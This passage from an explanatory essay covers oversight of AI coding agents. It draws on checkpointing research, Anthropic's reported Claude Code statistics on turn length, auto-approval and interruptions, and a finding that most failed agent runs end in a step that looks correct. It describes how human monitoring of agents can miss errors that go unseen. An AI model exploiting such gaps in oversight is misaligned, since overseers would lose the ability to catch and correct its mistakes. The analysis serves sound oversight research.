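An error can also become irreversible without any new action by the agent, if the owner deletes the last good saved state. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) analyzes this problem for computers whose errors stay hidden for a while. If the system can keep every saved state, the best interval between saves doesn't depend on how long errors usually stay hidden. But most systems can keep only a few saved states, so the last good one may be gone by the time someone discovers an error.

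How often people step in therefore matters, and it seems to be changing. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that half of the turns in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, then became somewhat shorter. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

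Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is reasonable when an agent's errors are easy to see, but many aren't. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct.
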